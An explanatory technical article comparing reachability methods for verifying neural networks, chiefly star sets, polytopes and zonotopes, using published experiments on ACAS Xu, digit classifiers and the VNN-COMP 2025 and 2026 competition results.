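The method matches star sets on ACAS Xu and does much better on images, but the set representation is only one possible reason. Koller and colleagues ran their tool on a laptop with a graphics processor and took the other tools' results from the competition, while nnenum runs only on CPUs. On cora, nnenum proved 20 instances safe and their tool proved 18, but nnenum fell behind because it found only 6 counterexamples, compared with their tool's 128. On the lattice networks, the difference was in the proofs, with 15 for their tool and 2 for nnenum.

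Refinement reduced the average number of ACAS Xu subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The longest run fell from 32.5 seconds to 15.1, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, because each subproblem took more work. Splitting the input box alone is already fast when there are only five inputs. On cora, refinement raised the share of instances solved from 40% to 81%, entirely by finding more counterexamples.

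They also replaced the approximate box with the exact one, computed by linear programming. On the 45 instances of ACAS Xu property 1, the average time rose from 1.0 to 823.3 seconds, while the average number of subproblems barely changed, from 277.6 to 277.0. Exact bounds were therefore not worth computing for this step. This result does not extend to the linear programs in exact star-set analysis, which determine whether a neuron needs a split.

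## What the measurements show

Star sets avoid the conversions that can make affine maps of H-polytopes slow, and zonotopes avoid linear programs. Several experiments and an annual competition roughly indicate how much time this saves. None of them completely isolates the effect of the set representation, because the programs they compare also differ in algorithms, code and hardware.

### Seventeen ACAS Xu cases

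In 2019, Tran and colleagues ran all three representations on 17 ACAS Xu cases, one for property 1, five for property 2 and eleven for property 3. The network is safe in every case. They also ran two methods that don't use these representations. One was Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues that adds rules for ReLUs to the simplex method. The other was DeepPoly, an over-approximation that bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions.

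The table shows how many cases each method proved safe. "Single star" is the approximate mode that never splits.

| Method | Cores | Property 1 (1 case) | Property 2 (5 cases) | Property 3 (11 cases) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 90 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 6.3 to 1,481 |
| Exact polytopes | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 233 to 2,759, with 7 timeouts |
| Reluplex | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 to 5,986 |
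| Zonotope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Single star | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 to 13.8 |

The exact star set method proved all 17 cases. The polytope method reached its one-hour limit on seven of them and took 36 to 80 times as long as star sets on the other ten. Both methods ran in parallel on 90 cores of the same type of server, so the number of cores doesn't explain the difference.

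Zonotopes were by far the fastest method but proved only five of the 17 cases safe. The exact analysis had shown that all 17 were safe, so the 12 failures come from over-approximation error. The single star proved 14 cases, including all five that zonotopes proved, but took about 70 to 200 times as long. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the ranges of the neurons' inputs, which the zonotope method computes with a sum and the star method computes by solving linear programs.

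The DeepPoly times are weak evidence of how fast the original method runs. They come from a new implementation inside NNV that solves linear programs to find each neuron's range, whereas the original substitutes its linear bounds backwards through the layers.

Exact star sets took almost 25 minutes on 90 cores to verify the property 1 case, while a zonotope took 0.07 seconds on one core. Bak and colleagues later explained that this property is easy for over-approximations because it is violated only if the "clear of conflict" score exceeds 1,500, and on this network the score never reaches 1. Even a very loose enclosure stays far below the limit, whereas exact analysis has to follow every on-off pattern, however far away the unsafe set is.

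Computing the reachable set took about 95% of the exact star-set method's time on average, and checking it against the unsafe set took the rest. Once the set has been computed, checking another property for the same inputs therefore takes little time. Tran and colleagues tested a second, stricter property on network 2-8, using the inputs of property 3. The network violated it, with 60 of the 421 star sets reaching the new unsafe region. Constructing the complete set of unsafe inputs took 0.99 seconds, whereas computing the reachable set and checking property 3 had taken 31 seconds.

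### How much of the speed-up comes from star sets

Tran and colleagues report that star sets were on average more than 70 times faster than polytopes. This average leaves out the property 1 case and counts each of the other six timeouts as a one-hour run for the polytope method. Recomputing it from the published times gives about 69. The average speedup over the ten cases that the polytope method finished is 50. The true average over all cases could be much higher than either number, because the time the polytope method would have needed for the rest is unknown.

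A larger uncertainty is the quality of the polytope code. The 2017 polytope verifier by Xiang and colleagues used a general-purpose Matlab package, which has to handle any polytope and any matrix, and the 2019 code probably relied on similar software. A program written for ACAS Xu could avoid most conversions between facets and corners by using a left inverse whenever a layer merges no points of the set. The measured factor of 36 to 80 comes from comparing star sets with one way of computing with polytopes, and a better polytope program would probably reduce it.

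The comparison with Reluplex depends heavily on hardware. On average the star-set method was 19 times faster, but it had 90 cores and Reluplex used one. For property 3 on network 2-8, Tran and colleagues also measured the effect of using fewer cores:

| Method | Cores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 |
| Exact star sets | 1 | 790 |
| Exact star sets | 10 | 80 |
| Exact star sets | 90 | 31 |

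On one core, star sets were slower than Reluplex. Using 90 cores made them 25 times faster, which is more than their average speedup over Reluplex. If the other cases gained as much from the extra cores, Reluplex would have been faster on most of them with equal hardware. Exact star-set analysis still has the advantage of being easy to parallelise.

### Image classifiers

The same paper tests five networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 input pixels. For each method, it measures the largest change to every pixel for which the method can still prove that the network's answer stays the same. The polytope method and Reluplex could not handle inputs with so many dimensions. Larger values in the table are better.

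| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Single star | Exact star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

Exact analysis gave a result only for the smallest network, but even there it ran out of memory on larger changes. It reached the one-hour limit on the other four networks. On the smallest network, the exact method's value is at least 21% higher than the single star's, so even the tightest over-approximation lost a good deal of precision.

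The single star certified changes 4% to 24% larger than the zonotope did on the networks with several layers. With one hidden layer, the three over-approximations gave the same values to within the search tolerance of 0.0001. This is consistent with relaxation errors building up from layer to layer, but the evidence is limited because Tran and colleagues tested only one image, of the digit one.

### Two star-set programs on the same paths

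The 2020 study by Bak and colleagues shows how much the implementation matters when the representation stays the same. They ran their program nnenum and NNV, the Matlab tool from the 2019 experiments, on the same laptop, using exact star sets in both. On property 9, each program explored 338,600 paths. NNV took 12,576 seconds, or about 37 milliseconds per path, and nnenum took 88 seconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond per path. nnenum was 143 times faster, mostly because steps such as the zonotope prefilter reduce the number of linear programs.

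This factor is larger than any that Tran and colleagues measured between star sets and polytopes on the cases that finished. A difference of 36 to 80 times between two programs is therefore not enough to show that one representation is better. The operation counts are stronger evidence for star sets over H-polytopes, because an affine map of a star set never takes more than a matrix product.

The study also includes two verifiers based on other methods. Neurify encloses the outputs with intervals and splits the input ranges when the enclosure is too loose. Marabou is a faster successor of Reluplex. The table gives times in seconds for properties 5 to 10, each of which concerns a single network. Property 6 has two parts. A dash means the tool gave no result.

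| Property | Outcome | nnenum | NNV, exact | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | 13 | 671 | 12 | 1,969 |
| 6, part 1 | safe | 67 | 6,230 | 3 | 12,425 |
| 6, part 2 | safe | 76 | 7,612 | 1 | 17,755 |
| 7 | unsafe | 5,948 | – | 804 | – |
| 8 | unsafe | 0.7 | – | 64 | – |
| 9 | safe | 88 | 12,576 | 393 | 15,235 |
| 10 | safe | 12 | 457 | 1 | 2,795 |

Neurify was faster than nnenum on five of these seven problems, sometimes by a wide margin. Exact analysis performed worst on property 7. The input set for this property is the whole input space, and nnenum went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

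On properties 1 to 4, only nnenum solved all 180 instances within ten minutes each. Neurify was usually faster on the instances it solved, and it was clearly better on property 1. But on properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster on problems that took more than about two seconds.

Bak and colleagues also tried ERAN, which combined zonotopes with integer programming. At the time, ERAN supported only property 9 of the ACAS Xu properties, which it proved in 318 seconds. It first divided the input box into 6,300 regions, a number its developers had chosen for this problem. The 318 seconds don't include the time they spent finding that number.

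### The single star on a larger sample

The single star proved 14 of 17 cases (82%) in 2019, but only 68 of 180 instances (38%) in the 2020 study. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because an over-approximation can't prove that a network is unsafe. Later competition results imply that 135 of the 180 instances are safe, so the single star proved about half of those. The 17 cases from 2019 were evidently easier than average for this method.

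The single star also saved little time where it succeeded. The largest difference was on property 3 and network 3-3, where exact analysis with nnenum took 3.1 seconds and the single star took 1.2. Bak and colleagues conclude that one over-approximate set brings little benefit on ACAS Xu. They expected DeepZ's zonotopes to do no better, since the zonotope relaxation is looser.

### The 2025 competition

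The annual competition VNN-COMP provides a broader comparison. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines that cost the same. Each team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one with fewer processors and a graphics processor. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600. The table lists the first six tools.

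| Tool | Main method | Benchmarks entered | Score | ACAS Xu instances solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 16 | 1,566.9 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 16 | 1,430.2 | 186 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 15 | 1,228.4 | 185 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 14 | 987.2 | 183 |
| NNV | star sets | 15 | 796.4 | 110 |
| nnenum | star sets | 11 | 740.3 | 186 |

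Branch and bound computes a quick bound, splits an input range or a neuron if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. PyRAT and CORA also split, but they compute their bounds with zonotopes. CORA ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but PyRAT did not. The star-set analysis in NNV and nnenum runs only on ordinary processors.

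On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved every instance within the limit of 116 seconds, including property 7, which had taken its exact mode 5,948 seconds on the laptop. The competition machine had about five times as many processor threads, which would not alone explain a speed-up of more than 50 times. By 2025, nnenum also used several levels of over-approximation before exact analysis, so its result can't be credited to exact star sets alone. NNV, which uses the same basic representation, solved only 110 instances.

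The overall scores count both proofs and counterexamples. Tools usually find counterexamples by searching for a bad input rather than by computing reachable sets, so counting only the proofs gives a better comparison of the set representations.

| Benchmark | Inputs | nnenum | NNV | CORA | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 71 | 137 | 139 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 340 | 172 | 338 | 331 | 433 |
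| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 125 | 49 | 88 | 121 | 131 |
| Image classification, cora | 784 or 3,072 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| Image classification, metaroom | 5,376 | 50 | 93 | 92 | 97 | 94 |
| 3-SAT formulas as networks | 2 to 100 | 9 | 2 | 50 | 9 | 50 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

No representation is consistently ahead. On the first three benchmarks, nnenum proved at least as many instances as either zonotope tool and at least about twice as many as NNV. Both nnenum and NNV use star sets, so the choice between these two programs mattered more there than the choice between star sets and zonotopes. On cora, the four set-based tools proved almost the same number of instances, but their scores ranged from 15 to 97 because nnenum found only 4 counterexamples and PyRAT found 128.

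Both star-set tools did badly on the lattice networks, although these have only two inputs. The input set is a wide square and the networks have up to 67 million parameters, so the neurons can probably cut the square into very many pieces. CORA and PyRAT can divide the square into smaller boxes, which is efficient with two inputs however many neurons there are.

### A disputed result for NNV

NNV came fifth in 2025, but its position depends on one benchmark. On CIFAR-100, which contains 200 problems about a photograph classifier, NNV reported 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and found 29 counterexamples. NNV's proofs and α,β-CROWN's counterexamples add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 of the 200 problems.

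The organisers scored the competition under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no margin of error when they reran the network, while the tolerant rule allowed an error of one millionth. NNV received the full 100 points for CIFAR-100 under the strict rule. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of its answers counted as wrong and it received none. NNV's total fell to 697.3, behind nnenum's 740.8.

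Star sets probably didn't cause these answers. For larger networks, NNV also has a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues don't break down NNV's results by method, but if NNV mostly used this one, that would explain why it reported so many more proofs than the leading tool, and its CIFAR-100 result would not be evidence about exact or over-approximate reachability.

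### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again. PyRAT came third, NNV fifth, CORA sixth and nnenum eleventh.

nnenum's low place is partly a matter of coverage. It entered 12 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, so it could earn at most half of the available points. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple came ninth. It looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, but it entered every benchmark.

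The Stony Brook group that maintains nnenum came second with a new tool, vibecheck, which it created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines star sets with zonotopes, integer programming, optimised linear bounds and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. The NNV group also entered n2v, a Python successor to NNV, which came eighth. It offers star sets, zonotopes and boxes, and solves its linear programs in batches.

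### Where exact star analysis is still in use

According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV now normally starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a relaxed star-set over-approximation, then a tighter one, and, as a last resort, exact analysis if the network and input set are small enough. For some benchmarks, it starts with exact analysis.

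This last step suits mostly small controllers with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Star-set tools also do well on some larger networks when the input set is narrow. In 2025, nnenum proved all 59 safe instances of an aircraft taxiing benchmark whose networks have four inputs. It also solved all 62 instances of an equipment maintenance benchmark whose networks have 400 to 800 inputs, though the robustness problems in that benchmark vary at most 16 inputs.

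On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, nnenum solved 15 of the 18 instances in 2025, compared with 14 for PyRAT and 18 for α,β-CROWN. Some instances change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. When few values change, a star set needs few generators even in a very large network. NNV found the one counterexample but proved none of the safe instances.

NNV can fail to verify a network with few inputs if the input set is wide. Another 2025 benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems with two to six inputs, requires a proof over the entire state space. NNV proved none of its six safe instances, while α,β-CROWN and CORA proved all six.
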